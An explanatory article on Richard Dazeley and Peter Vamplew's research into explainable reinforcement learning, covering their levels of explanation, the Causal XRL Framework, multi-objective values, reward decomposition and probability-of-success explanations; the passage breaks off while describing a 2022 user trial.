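# Richard Dazeley and Peter Vamplew on explainable reinforcement learning and human-aligned explanation

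## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself at different levels?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Since 2019, Richard Dazeley of Deakin University and Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia have worked with several co-authors, chiefly Francisco Cruz, on how an AI agent (a system that perceives an environment and acts in it) could explain its behaviour to non-experts. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations into levels by how much they draw on the agent's goals and on the agent's model of others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, preprint August 2021, journal version 2023) applies these levels to reinforcement learning with a map of causes called the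 Causal XRL Framework.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Dazeley and colleagues mention a robot that takes the long way round a room because a vase stands in a narrow part of the direct route. The robot's position is the state, and its possible moves, such as one step ahead or one step to the left, are the actions. The designer sets the reward, which we can suppose is minus 1 for every step, so that the robot hurries, and plus 10 for reaching the door. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

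Many agents find a good policy by learning Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. If the direct route takes three steps, the Q-value of the first step ahead is 10 − 3 = 7. If the detour takes six, the Q-value of the first step to the left is 10 − 6 = 4. The robot has to learn these values. After each step, it moves its estimate for that step towards the reward it has just received plus the highest Q-value available in the new state. After one step along the direct route, the best remaining total is 8, so the Q-value of that first step approaches −1 + 8 = 7. Because 7 is higher than 4, a robot that always picks the action with the highest Q-value takes the direct route past the vase.

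Now suppose that the direct route carries a 50% chance of breaking the vase, and the designer sets a penalty of 10 for breaking it. The expected penalty is 5, so the value of the direct route falls to 2 and the robot takes the detour, which is worth 4. These totals no longer show why. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate value for each objective instead of one total. The direct route scores 7 for speed and −5 for safety, the detour scores 4 and 0, and a further rule weighs the two objectives. The separate values show the reason for the detour, which gives up 3 points of speed to avoid 5 points of expected damage.

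### Explanations built for developers

Dazeley and colleagues object that most XAI methods interpret one decision at a time, from one set of inputs, and mainly serve developers. A typical method marks the parts of a photograph that most affected an image classifier's label. Dazeley and colleagues liken such methods to a good debugging tool, which helps a programmer confirm that code runs correctly but takes expertise to read. They understand why the field began there, since most AI systems perform a single task and an image classifier has no motives to explain. A self-driving car, however, combines perception with memories, goals and predictions about other road users. A passenger who saw which pixels mattered most in the last camera frame would still not know why the car had kept to its lane.

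The complaint builds on one by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), who argued in *Explainable AI* that most researchers were building explanatory agents for themselves rather than for the intended users. They examined the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Fourteen of the 17 presented something to evaluate, but only four of those used data from studies of human behaviour. The sample is small and they offered it only as an illustration, though the list came from the research community. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) similarly concludes that XAI research remains mainly technical and that researchers' interests drive it more than users' needs.

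### What people expect of an explanation

Dazeley's group drew on Tim Miller's account of how people explain things to each other. Miller was then a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings.

The finding he stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and philosophers call the two the fact and the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain that just as well. A contrastive explanation has to name something that differs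 between the two cases. The explainer can therefore ignore every cause that the fact and foil share, but a machine may have to guess the foil. Recent work on explainable reinforcement learning, such as *BXRL* (2026), still starts from this finding.

People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes from a chain that could in principle reach back to the Big Bang. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause accompanies them. Finally, explanation is social, because the explainer fits it to what the other person already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about a man named George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. The experimenters had told some participants that their partner knew about George, others that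 their partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and the rest that their partner knew about neither. Participants chose the causes they thought their partner had not yet heard.

Miller divides explanation into two processes. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. In the social process, the explainer communicates the result, usually through an exchange with the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. On this view, displaying a causal chain on a screen does not by itself explain the event, even if every link is correct. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying XAI methods, relies on a similar distinction between interpreting a model and explaining it to someone. Dazeley and colleagues adopted Miller's division and asked what an AI agent's cognitive process could contribute to the social process.

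### The four levels and meta-explanation

Dazeley and colleagues propose four levels of explanation, each of which adds something to the level below, and a meta-explanation that can accompany any of them. Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, which recalls an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman. That accident happened on 18 March 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), not in 2017 as Dazeley and colleagues write. For each level, they made up a reason that a car in such a situation ought to be able to give, without claiming to explain the Tempe crash itself.

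A reactive (zero-order) explanation covers only the agent's reaction to the inputs it has just perceived. In the example, it would be that the system did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. An explainee can ask which objects the sensors picked up, which features counted most, or whether a different input would have changed the decision. The great majority of XAI methods in 2021 worked at this level. Dazeley and colleagues regard it as the foundation of the other levels because it exposes systems that reach right answers for the wrong reasons. They retell an urban legend about a classifier that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had actually learned the direction of the shadows, since the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in the morning and those without in the afternoon.

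A disposition (first-order) explanation adds the internal motives behind the decision. An agent's disposition is its current goal, beliefs or priorities, which can change as it acts. The car in the example stayed in the right lane because its exit was approaching. A belief here is just something the agent treats as true of its environment, such as the remembered location of an object its sensors can no longer detect, and a desire is just an aim that the agent has learned or a designer has set. Many systems have too few beliefs or desires for this level to be useful. A classifier's only motive is to make its prediction, and every explanation of an agent with one fixed goal would give the same goal. This level becomes informative when an agent switches between goals or weighs several objectives, like the robot with separate values for speed and safety.

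A social (second-order) explanation attributes a decision to the agent's beliefs about its own or other actors' mental states. Here, the car believed that the person was giving way. If the car uses a neural network to predict where pedestrians will walk, an explanation of how the network reached its prediction is still reactive, because it concerns only that model's inputs and output. A social explanation has to cover how the prediction changed what the car did. Dazeley and colleagues found a good deal of research on predicting people's behaviour but very little on how such predictions change an agent's actions.

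A cultural (Nth-order) explanation accounts for a decision by what the agent has concluded that others expect of it, separately from its main objective. For example, the car drove on because it had the right of way and assumed that the pedestrian expected it to. In an Australian shopping centre, two people walking towards each other each step to the left and expect the other to do the same, but a visitor to the United States who steps left may cause a collision. A car that knew nothing of such expectations might give way to everyone and make no progress. These expectations can be nested indefinitely, since one actor can have a view of another's view of the first actor's view, and Dazeley, Vamplew and their colleagues group all orders above the second under this heading. In practice, the cultural level is hard to separate from the social level. At one point they attribute the car's decision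 to its prediction that the pedestrian would give way, but then word the explanation as a belief about what the pedestrian expected of the car.

A meta-explanation describes how the system generated or selected an explanation. If the car reports that it expected the pedestrian to give way, the meta-explanation covers how it arrived at that expectation and how it chose this explanation over others. Dazeley and Vamplew include meta-explanations as a safeguard against explanations that satisfy or persuade people without being accurate.

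Few systems can offer more than one level of explanation because the levels draw on different pieces of software. In deep reinforcement learning, for example, a reactive explanation comes from the neural network that interprets the camera image, and a disposition explanation comes from the reinforcement learning component that pursues the goal. Dazeley and colleagues use the term Broad-XAI for combining explanations from several parts of an AI system into one coherent account of its behaviour. Their full design has four parts: perception, a store of the agent's own motives and memories, a model of other actors, and a behaviour model that picks the action. Each level covers a different influence between these parts. Reactive explanations describe how perception affects behaviour, disposition explanations describe how the agent's motives affect it, and social explanations describe how the model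 of other actors affects it. Cultural explanations describe how the model of other actors and the agent's motives affect each other.

### Why ethology and not human psychology

The orders come from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call on seeing a snake may simply be reacting, with no intention. A monkey that heads for a patch of rich colour in the trees may want fruit. A zoo monkey that sees its keeper carrying a bucket may conclude that the keeper intends to feed it, though ethologists disagree about whether the monkey grasps the intention or only predicts the behaviour. The scale suits creatures whose minds may be much simpler than ours, because an observer can start by assuming no intentions and add them one order at a time.

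Psychology textbooks explain human behaviour from the top down, starting with social and cultural influences, then personal ones such as personality and memory, and finally biology. Dazeley and colleagues consider this the wrong order for building explanations of AI, because AI systems start from data rather than social life. Most only react, some have goals, and few take others' expectations into account, so a bottom-up scale follows what the software does. The group also rejected two scales that Miller reviews. Aristotle's four causes describe the form of finished explanations but give little idea of how to generate one. David Marr's levels of analysis, from cognitive science, concern how a system computes its decisions, not how it produces explanations.

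Miller's advice to start from human explanation is based on how the explainee thinks, and does not assume that AI thinks like a person. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller argues that if people do this with triangles, they will expect an AI agent to explain itself in the same terms as a human being. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the practical argument that it is easier for an AI system to imitate human explanation than for people to get used to an unfamiliar kind.

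Dazeley and colleagues object that AI cognition differs so much from human cognition that human-like explanations are hard to extract from it. This seems right but incomplete. A system that gives a human-sounding reason has invented it if nothing inside the system matches. But Miller had already seen part of the difficulty. He suggested that an agent keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making purely for explanation, and he accepted that this model might only approximate the original. He also left the choice of levels open, advising researchers to adopt one of the scales he reviewed "or some other sensible model". The 2021 levels probably qualify. Their upper half consists of beliefs, desires and expectations, the everyday vocabulary Miller recommends, so the two sides disagree less about what an explanation should contain than about where its design should begin.

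Neither side has compared the two starting points in an experiment. Miller's paper is a survey, and the 2021 paper is conceptual. Later papers use different levels. The top level in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) is explanation to society at large, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes algorithmic, psychological and behavioural levels. "Level" therefore has no settled meaning in XAI, but in the work of Dazeley's group it always refers to how much the agent took into account when it acted.

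### The three-stage conversation

Dazeley and colleagues build their levels from the bottom up, but their agent explains itself to people from the top down, because that is how people give and receive explanations. They work through the question "why didn't the car give way to the pedestrian pushing a bicycle?"

The authors propose that the car explain itself in a cycle of three stages rather than give all its reasons at once. The full answer would be that it perceived the pedestrian, wanted to stay in the right lane for the exit, believed that the person would give way, and had the right of way and thought the person would expect it to continue. The authors reject this answer because people prefer explanations that cite few causes and fit what they already know, and the long answer isn't adapted to what this explainee knows.

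The agent first interprets the question using a model of the explainee, because an accident investigator and a passenger may use the same words but want different things. Some questions make the level clear. For example, asking what the car perceived just before the collision calls for a reactive explanation. The agent could answer the question about giving way at any of the four levels.

Then the agent checks the question for false assumptions. Here, the explainee assumes that there was a pedestrian with a bicycle and that the car detected them. If the car never detected the pedestrian, an answer about right of way would mislead the explainee. The agent should instead go straight to the reactive level and report what it did and did not perceive. Correcting the assumption will probably resolve the explainee's confusion.

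If the assumptions hold, the agent answers from the highest relevant level that contributed to the decision and that it has not yet explained. Here that is the cultural level. The car judged that it had priority and that the pedestrian would expect it to keep going. The authors like the brevity of this answer, which also implies that the car had perceived the pedestrian and considered what the pedestrian expected.

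The agent then gauges the explainee's response. It aims for quiescence, where the explainee understands and accepts the explanation and has no further questions. Otherwise, the cycle repeats. If the explainee asks whether the pedestrian showed any sign of giving way, or looks confused, the agent can try a lower-level explanation. The explainee may instead start a new line of questioning by asking why the car was in the right lane, which a disposition explanation would naturally answer. The conversation can also end without quiescence if the explainee rejects the explanation or gives up in frustration.

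This design is demanding because the agent needs a working model of the person it is talking to, and Dazeley and colleagues say that building such a system is well beyond the scope of their paper. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) still described practical conversational XAI as being in its early stages. Quiescence, when the person stops asking questions, also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate, since people may stop because an answer is agreeable rather than because it is correct.

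The Tempe crash suggests that the check on assumptions may not have a simple yes or no answer. The NTSB found that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. An accurate reactive explanation would have to report that the car had detected something but failed to identify it. Dazeley and colleagues want cars to explain such accidents without experts having to go through the log files, but even a perfect account of this car's reasoning would have missed the probable cause. The investigators concluded that this was the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and they listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

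## How can a reinforcement learning agent explain its goals and trade-offs?

An agent can hold a three-stage conversation only if it has reasons to report at each level. In their 2023 paper on Broad-XAI, Dazeley and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as the part of the system that would supply those reasons. They offer a conceptual framework and survey existing methods, but they did not build the system. They present its components as targets for other researchers.

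### Why reinforcement learning suits explanation

A reinforcement learning agent's next state depends largely on the action it has just taken, whereas the label an image classifier gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Each of the agent's steps therefore carries a small piece of causal information, namely that a particular action in one state led to another state. A series of steps can show how an early action made a later one possible, or what the agent predicts will follow from its present choice. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that the link between action and outcome is imperfect, because a wheel may slip or another actor may intervene.

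Dazeley and Vamplew also argue that reinforcement learning agents, unlike classifiers, have aims worth explaining. Some agents find their own sub-goals or switch between objectives, so people nearby may not know what an agent is pursuing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised commentators with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Even the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he had examined the program's calculations, which ordinary users cannot do.

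### From everyday explanation to the Causal XRL Framework

The framework adapts the Causal Explanation Network (CEN), a psychological model that Böhm and Pfister (2015) proposed in *How people explain their own and others’ behavior* to describe the causes people look for when they explain behaviour. In their model, people first classify the behaviour, and its class brings certain causes to mind. A tennis player may attribute a victory to talent or hard practice, but people explain sadness by looking for an event that caused it.

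The CEN has seven categories and 13 rules about which category can cause which. For example, goals cause actions, and higher goals or temporary states cause goals. John calls a friend because he wants to invite him over, and he wants to invite him because he is bored. In one of Böhm and Pfister's two experiments, participants' own explanations followed the rules. In the other, participants were quicker and more likely to produce explanations that fitted the rules than explanations that did not.

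Dazeley and colleagues created the Causal XRL Framework (CXF) by keeping the seven categories and their causal pathways, renaming three categories and matching each to a level of explanation.

| CXF node | Name in the CEN | What it covers in an agent | Main causes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Stimulus attribute | What the agent detects and infers about its surroundings | Starting point | Reactive |
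| Expectation | Disposition | What the agent believes others expect of it | Starting point | Cultural |
| Disposition | Temporary state | Current internal motives, such as a changed priority or a simulated emotion | Perception, expectation, event | Disposition |
| Goal | Goal | The aim or objective the agent is pursuing | Disposition, higher goal | Disposition |
| Event | Event | Something outside the agent's control | Chance, other actors, earlier events | Social |
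| Action | Action | What the agent chose to do | Goal | Reactive |
| Outcome | Outcome | The resulting change in the environment or the agent | Action, event | Reactive |

"Disposition" means a lasting trait, such as clumsiness, in the CEN, but a passing condition in the CXF. The CEN calls such a condition a "temporary state", a term Dazeley's group avoided because "state" already has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning.

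Dazeley and colleagues mention the unwritten rule that people stay out of a doctor's way in an emergency ward. Suppose a delivery robot there detects a doctor running towards it (perception) and believes that staff expect it to keep clear (expectation). Its priority shifts from speed to staying out of the way (disposition), so it aims for the side of the corridor (goal), turns left (action) and delivers its samples late (outcome). A wheel slipping on a wet floor (event) could also have made it late. The robot doesn't have to explain the whole chain, just as someone who scratched her hand in a fall can say that she tripped and let the listener infer the rest.

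The two models match less closely than they appear to in the table. Dazeley's group treat an expectation in the CXF as equivalent to a disposition in the CEN, but a disposition is a person's own trait, whereas an expectation comes from others. A clumsy disposition can cause a fall in the CEN, but it is hard to see how other people's expectations could make a wheel slip. A robot's own lasting weaknesses, such as a poor grip, also have no obvious place in the CXF. Events fit awkwardly at the social level too, because an event such as a wet floor has no beliefs or intentions. The group put events there because the agent must predict what would have happened without them, which often means modelling other actors.

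### The simplified framework

Most of the research that Dazeley and colleagues surveyed covers only perception, action and outcome. They therefore drew a simplified CXF with those three nodes and a direct link from perception to action, which replaces everything between them in the full version. All three nodes belong to the reactive level. The simplified version assumes that the designer has given the agent a single fixed goal, so there is no choice of goal to explain.

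At this level, an agent can still explain how its inputs led to its action and compare the likely results of two actions. One method in the survey, by Greydanus and colleagues, produces separate maps of the image features that influenced an agent's choice of action and those that influenced its estimate of future reward. Another, by Madumal and colleagues, learns a causal model of the strategy game StarCraft II and uses it to answer "why" and "why not" questions.

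Many methods for explaining why an agent chose one action over another rely on the user to name the alternative. That is impractical for a self-driving car, which could have turned its steering wheel to any number of other angles. In 2023 Dazeley's group knew of no value-based reinforcement learning method that predicted which alternative the user had in mind.

### Separate values for separate objectives

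As with the robot and the vase, an agent with a single total for each route can answer "why not the other route?" only by reporting that the other route scored lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short route scores 9 for speed and 2 for safety, and a long route scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, the totals are:

- short route: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5
- long route: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7

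The agent takes the long route. A route that scored 10 for speed and 4 for safety would also total 7, but it would beat the short route on both counts, so there would be no trade-off to explain. The two cases can be distinguished by their separate values. For the long route, these values support the kind of answer that Dazeley and colleagues have in mind: "While X was the fastest action, I chose Y because it was safer". They also help identify an alternative to compare, since a person who questions a slow route is probably thinking of the fastest one.

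The agent can also work out what would have changed its decision. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the short route scores 2 + 7*w* and the long route scores 8 − 2*w*. These are equal at *w* = 2/3, so the agent would have taken the short route if speed had counted more than twice as much as safety. In the CXF, the objectives belong to the goal node, and a change in their weights is a change of disposition. Vamplew and colleagues had already built agents that switch between objectives using Q-steering. While such an agent pursues one objective, its drive towards the other can grow until it switches. An explanation of the switch would have to report this drive as well as the two values.

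Vamplew's case for separate objectives began with AI alignment rather than explanation. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require it to weigh several factors that may conflict. They argued that the usual approach, in which an agent maximises one expected total, supports such decisions poorly. They proposed keeping a separate value for each factor and choosing between actions by a non-linear rule instead of a weighted sum. Vamplew and Foale (2021) later made a similar case against the hypothesis that a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. More recently, Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, gives helpfulness and honesty as an example of competing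 objectives in AI alignment.

In the invented example, equal weights would favour a short route with a speed of 13 despite its safety score of 2, because enough speed can make up for any danger. A non-linear rule might reject every route that scores below 5 for safety and then choose the fastest of the rest, which would exclude the short route at any speed. The accurate explanation would also change, from "the extra safety was worth the delay" to "the short route was not safe enough". An agent that reported only its separate values, without the rule, would leave out this difference.

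### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gets similar explanations from an agent that still maximises one total. Before training, the designer splits the reward into meaningful parts, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is then a sum:

Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

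To compare two actions, the method subtracts one set of values from the other. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the result a reward difference explanation. Subtracting the short route's values from the long route's gives −3 for speed and +6 for safety. Such a list becomes hard to read when it has many parts, so a minimal sufficient explanation cites only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which in this example is safety alone.

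Reward decomposition uses the same arithmetic as multi-objective reinforcement learning, but the agent makes its decision differently. It adds the parts of the reward together, so it cannot enforce a minimum level of safety that no gain in speed can override. Multi-objective methods allow such rules, and many of them produce a set of policies with different trade-offs for a person to choose from. Reward decomposition may still suit a designer who accepts the total and only wants to know what went into it.

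In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested explanations of an agent on 124 non-experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists the study among the uses of reward decomposition. Dazeley and colleagues report that participants understood the agent significantly better when they received explanations of both its perception and its behaviour than when they received one or neither, but that the combination took disproportionate mental effort. Dazeley's group see this as a reason to give explanations one at a time in conversation.

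Separate values cover only the objectives a designer thought to name. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simulated submarine that balances treasure value against travel time. They placed treasures on both sides of the map so that two policies with similar scores could head in opposite directions. If one side were another country's waters, the difference would matter a great deal, but neither score would reflect it. Their method compares recordings of the policies' behaviour and flags pairs that score alike but act differently. A person still has to judge whether the difference matters.

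### When does a stated goal describe the agent?

Dazeley and colleagues concede that a model-free agent's goals are difficult to explain because it essentially has a habit rather than a goal. It has learned which action scores best in each state, but it has no explicit model of how its environment responds to its actions, so it does not project their effects and connect them with a goal. They consider the distinction between habit and goal trivial for most applications, where the agent has one goal and a habit that achieves it. For more meaningful explanations, they recommend agents with several goals.

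Having several goals gives the agent more to explain, but it does not remove the difficulty. An agent with separate values for speed and safety may simply have two habits. A better test is whether something inside the agent corresponds to the stated reason, and whether changing it would change what the agent does. "I chose Y because it was safer" passes this test for the agent with separate route values, because its safety values entered the comparison and raising the short route's safety score from 2 to 6 would have reversed the choice. "I wanted to protect the pedestrians" would fail unless the agent represented pedestrians. An agent with only a single total has no safety value to report, so even "I chose Y because it was safer" would be an outside interpretation of its behavior.

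Describing model-free agents as habitual also understates what some of them do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal activity, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

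The researchers then altered the activity in levels designed with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. When they changed its planned walking route, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, against about 30% for random changes of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random changes. If this agent reported that it was going to push a box to a certain target, it could be describing a plan that guides its moves. Bush and colleagues leave open whether model-free agents in general learn to plan. A plan also shows only where the box will go, not which of several objectives favoured that route.

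Checks of this kind matter because the CXF could make a false explanation sound natural. Böhm and Pfister aimed to describe how ordinary people explain behaviour, and they warn that these folk theories "might be completely wrong" as scientific theories. Dazeley and colleagues apply the same categories to processes inside an agent. In the 2021 preprint, they came close to raising this problem when they introduced explanation through the example of myths and remarked that a myth need not be based on fact to help people live together. The 2023 version still uses the example but omits that remark.

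### Which gaps has later work filled?

In 2023 Dazeley and colleagues found some early attempts to explain actions by comparing objectives. They knew of no reinforcement learning research that explained why an agent was pursuing its current goal, how its disposition had changed that goal, how an unexpected event had affected it, or which expectations it was trying to meet.

Later work has made some progress on strategies and trade-offs. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) turns records of an agent's behaviour into graphs of cause and effect. It tests the method on MicroRTS, a small war game in which two sides gather resources and build units. Experts first choose features that people can understand, such as the number of barracks on each side. A statistical model then estimates how a change in one feature would affect another, with the other features held constant. The method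 draws an arrow between two features if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. In one game, the arrows ran from blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and from those to fewer red heavy units. This summarises a strategy that is hard to see in individual moves.

The graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86% accuracy in a reduced version of the game, compared with 80% for a decision tree, although the tree did better on a simple pole-balancing task. In a study with eight experienced players, participants answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the graphs and four of eight with feature-importance scores. The conditions also differed in that only participants without the graphs could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues present the result as exploratory.

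They cite the 2023 framework but do not implement it, and their graphs have no nodes for the agent's goals or dispositions. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning. An arrow may therefore help someone predict what the agent will do without showing that the agent was pursuing the strategy as a goal.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) divides recordings of a multi-objective agent into short segments, groups similar movements, and trains copies of the agent with one group missing from the data. If a copy gains on one objective and loses on another, the missing movements probably shaped the trade-off. For a simulated running robot that gave speed and energy saving equal weight, removing one group raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Video showed that this group consisted of small,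 slow hops. This is more informative than a pair of Q-values because it identifies the behaviour that produces the trade-off. But the method explains copies rather than the original agent, and even the copy trained on all the data scored about 10% lower for speed than the original.

*Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead relates a policy's internal parameters to its performance on each objective. Few such methods exist so far. In *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rosero calls the overlap between the two fields "largely underexplored". His open questions include how to explain decisions when a user's preferences change and how to give causal explanations of trade-offs.

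Dispositions and events remain difficult to explain. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, list two related open problems, which are how an agent should account for events that its model did not capture and how it should explain a change of plan. Neither CausalXRL nor TREX represents what people expect of the agent. Some expectations, such as traffic laws, are easy to write down, and an agent could cite them directly. But to explain that it was keeping out of a doctor's way, it would first need a model of what the people around it expect, and Dazeley and colleagues thought that a reinforcement learning agent could get one only from additional systems.

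## What has been built and tested?

With other co-authors, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz have built and tested a way for a robot to justify a move by the estimated probability that it will lead to completing the task. They have also built and tested an agent that apologises when it upsets someone and then changes its priorities. Both are smaller than the full conversational agent, which they have not built.

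### From Q-values to chances of success

Q-values are in units of reward, which mean little to anyone who did not set the rewards. The slides *Explainable Robotic Systems* (2023) give the example of a robot crossing a grid. In one square, the Q-values of moving down, right and left were −0.181, −0.411 and −0.998. The same moves had a 73.6%, 65.6% and 0% chance of reaching the goal, which someone asking why the robot didn't go left can understand.

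Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compared three ways of calculating such figures. The oldest, which Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew introduced in 2019, is to count. During each attempt at the task, the agent remembers every combination of state and action it goes through. It then divides the number of times a combination occurred in a successful attempt, T_s, by the number of times it occurred at all, T_t:

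P_s = T_s / T_t

If the robot has turned right in the first room 50 times and reached the goal in 35 of those attempts, turning right has a 70% probability of success. This figure comes directly from experience, but the memory required grows with the number of states, the number of actions, and the number and length of the attempts. For this reason, Cruz and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for real-world robots. Early failures also remain in the counts after the robot has learned the task.

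A second method learns the probability alongside the Q-values. The agent keeps a P-value for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how far one step moves the estimate. The flag φ is 1 if the step has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose the step does not complete the task, the current P-value is 0.5, the next one is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the value used in the group's experiments. The estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.59. Storing P-values as well as Q-values roughly doubles the memory the agent needs, and an agent that runs on a neural network needs a second network. The advantage is that the P-values depend only on success. Designers often add small extra rewards to speed up learning, and these affect the Q-values but do not change φ.

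The third method needs no extra memory because it works backwards from the Q-value. Reinforcement learning agents usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If the only reward, R, comes at the end of the task, an action that is *n* steps from the end has a Q-value of about R × γⁿ, so the Q-value gives an estimate of the distance. Cruz and colleagues rescale this distance into a probability:

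P_s ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

The method sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. σ is the share of moves that may go wrong, which is 0 in a fully predictable environment. For a Q-value of 0.621 and a final reward of 1, the logarithm is −0.207. Half of that is about −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%.

The formula converts a Q-value of 0.1 to a 50% chance of success and a Q-value of 0.01 to 0%. Cruz and colleagues did not derive the curve from probability theory, but chose it because it resembled the results of the other two methods. Its input is a measure of distance. With their γ of 0.9, a robot that is certain to reach its goal in about 22 steps has a Q-value of 0.1, so it would report a 50% chance of success. At 44 steps, it would report 0%. The formula is also undefined for negative Q-values, such as those on the grid. It works best in short tasks where the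 reward comes only at the end.

### How well the three methods agree

Cruz and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated robot that had to find a table in a building of six rooms. Two symmetrical routes led to the table, and each of the four rooms along the way had an exit that ended the attempt in failure. The robot could go left, go right or stay. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 attempts and averaged the results, once with predictable moves and once with 10% randomness.

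After 50 attempts with predictable moves, counting gave a success rate of 70.5% for going right first, 64.2% for staying put and 48.1% for going left. The robot could therefore explain that it went right because that had the best chance of success. This explanation matched the robot's experience but was misleading about the building, which is symmetrical, so right is no better than left. The agents favoured the right because they had explored that side first, and in the run with randomness they favoured the left, by 69.0% to 51.0%. By the end of training all three options had similar values, so the robot could no longer give this reason for choosing one direction over the other.

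The researchers then used the counts as a baseline for the two methods that need fewer computing resources. As a control, they added 20% random noise to the counts. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the baseline) across the three possible first moves.

| Method | Predictable moves | 10% randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned P-value | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 |
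| Transformed Q-value | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 |
| Counts with added noise | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 |

Measured by the square root of the error, the transformed Q-values were typically 7 to 10 percentage points from the baseline and the P-values 10 to 13. For the move to the right under randomness, the P-values had a slightly larger error than the noisy control (0.0171 against 0.0166), but they followed the baseline's rise over training much more closely.

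I would read the good score of the transformed Q-value with some caution -

Cruz and colleagues had designed the formula to resemble the other methods, and early failures lower the estimates based on counts. They do not report checking whether moves to which a trained robot assigns an 89.7% chance of success succeed about nine times in ten. One quoted figure also doesn't match the formula. For a Q-value of 0.744, the formula gives 93.6%, but the robot's explanation gave 95.8%.

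The researchers also tried the formula on a harder task, in which a robot arm sorts six objects using only camera images. Counting is not feasible in this task, so they had no baseline for the result. The formula estimated a 59% chance of sorting everything if the arm grabbed an object, against 38% if it moved left. But the arm received a reward for each object as well as one at the end, which breaks the assumption behind the formula. In both tasks, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves because the agents could not yet generate them automatically.

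### The 2022 user trial

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested whether people find the percentages more useful than the Q-values. They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed responses from 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw a robot before and after eight moves, two in each of four scenarios: a grid-shaped island, the six rooms, the sorting arm, and a real humanoid robot in a version of the six rooms.

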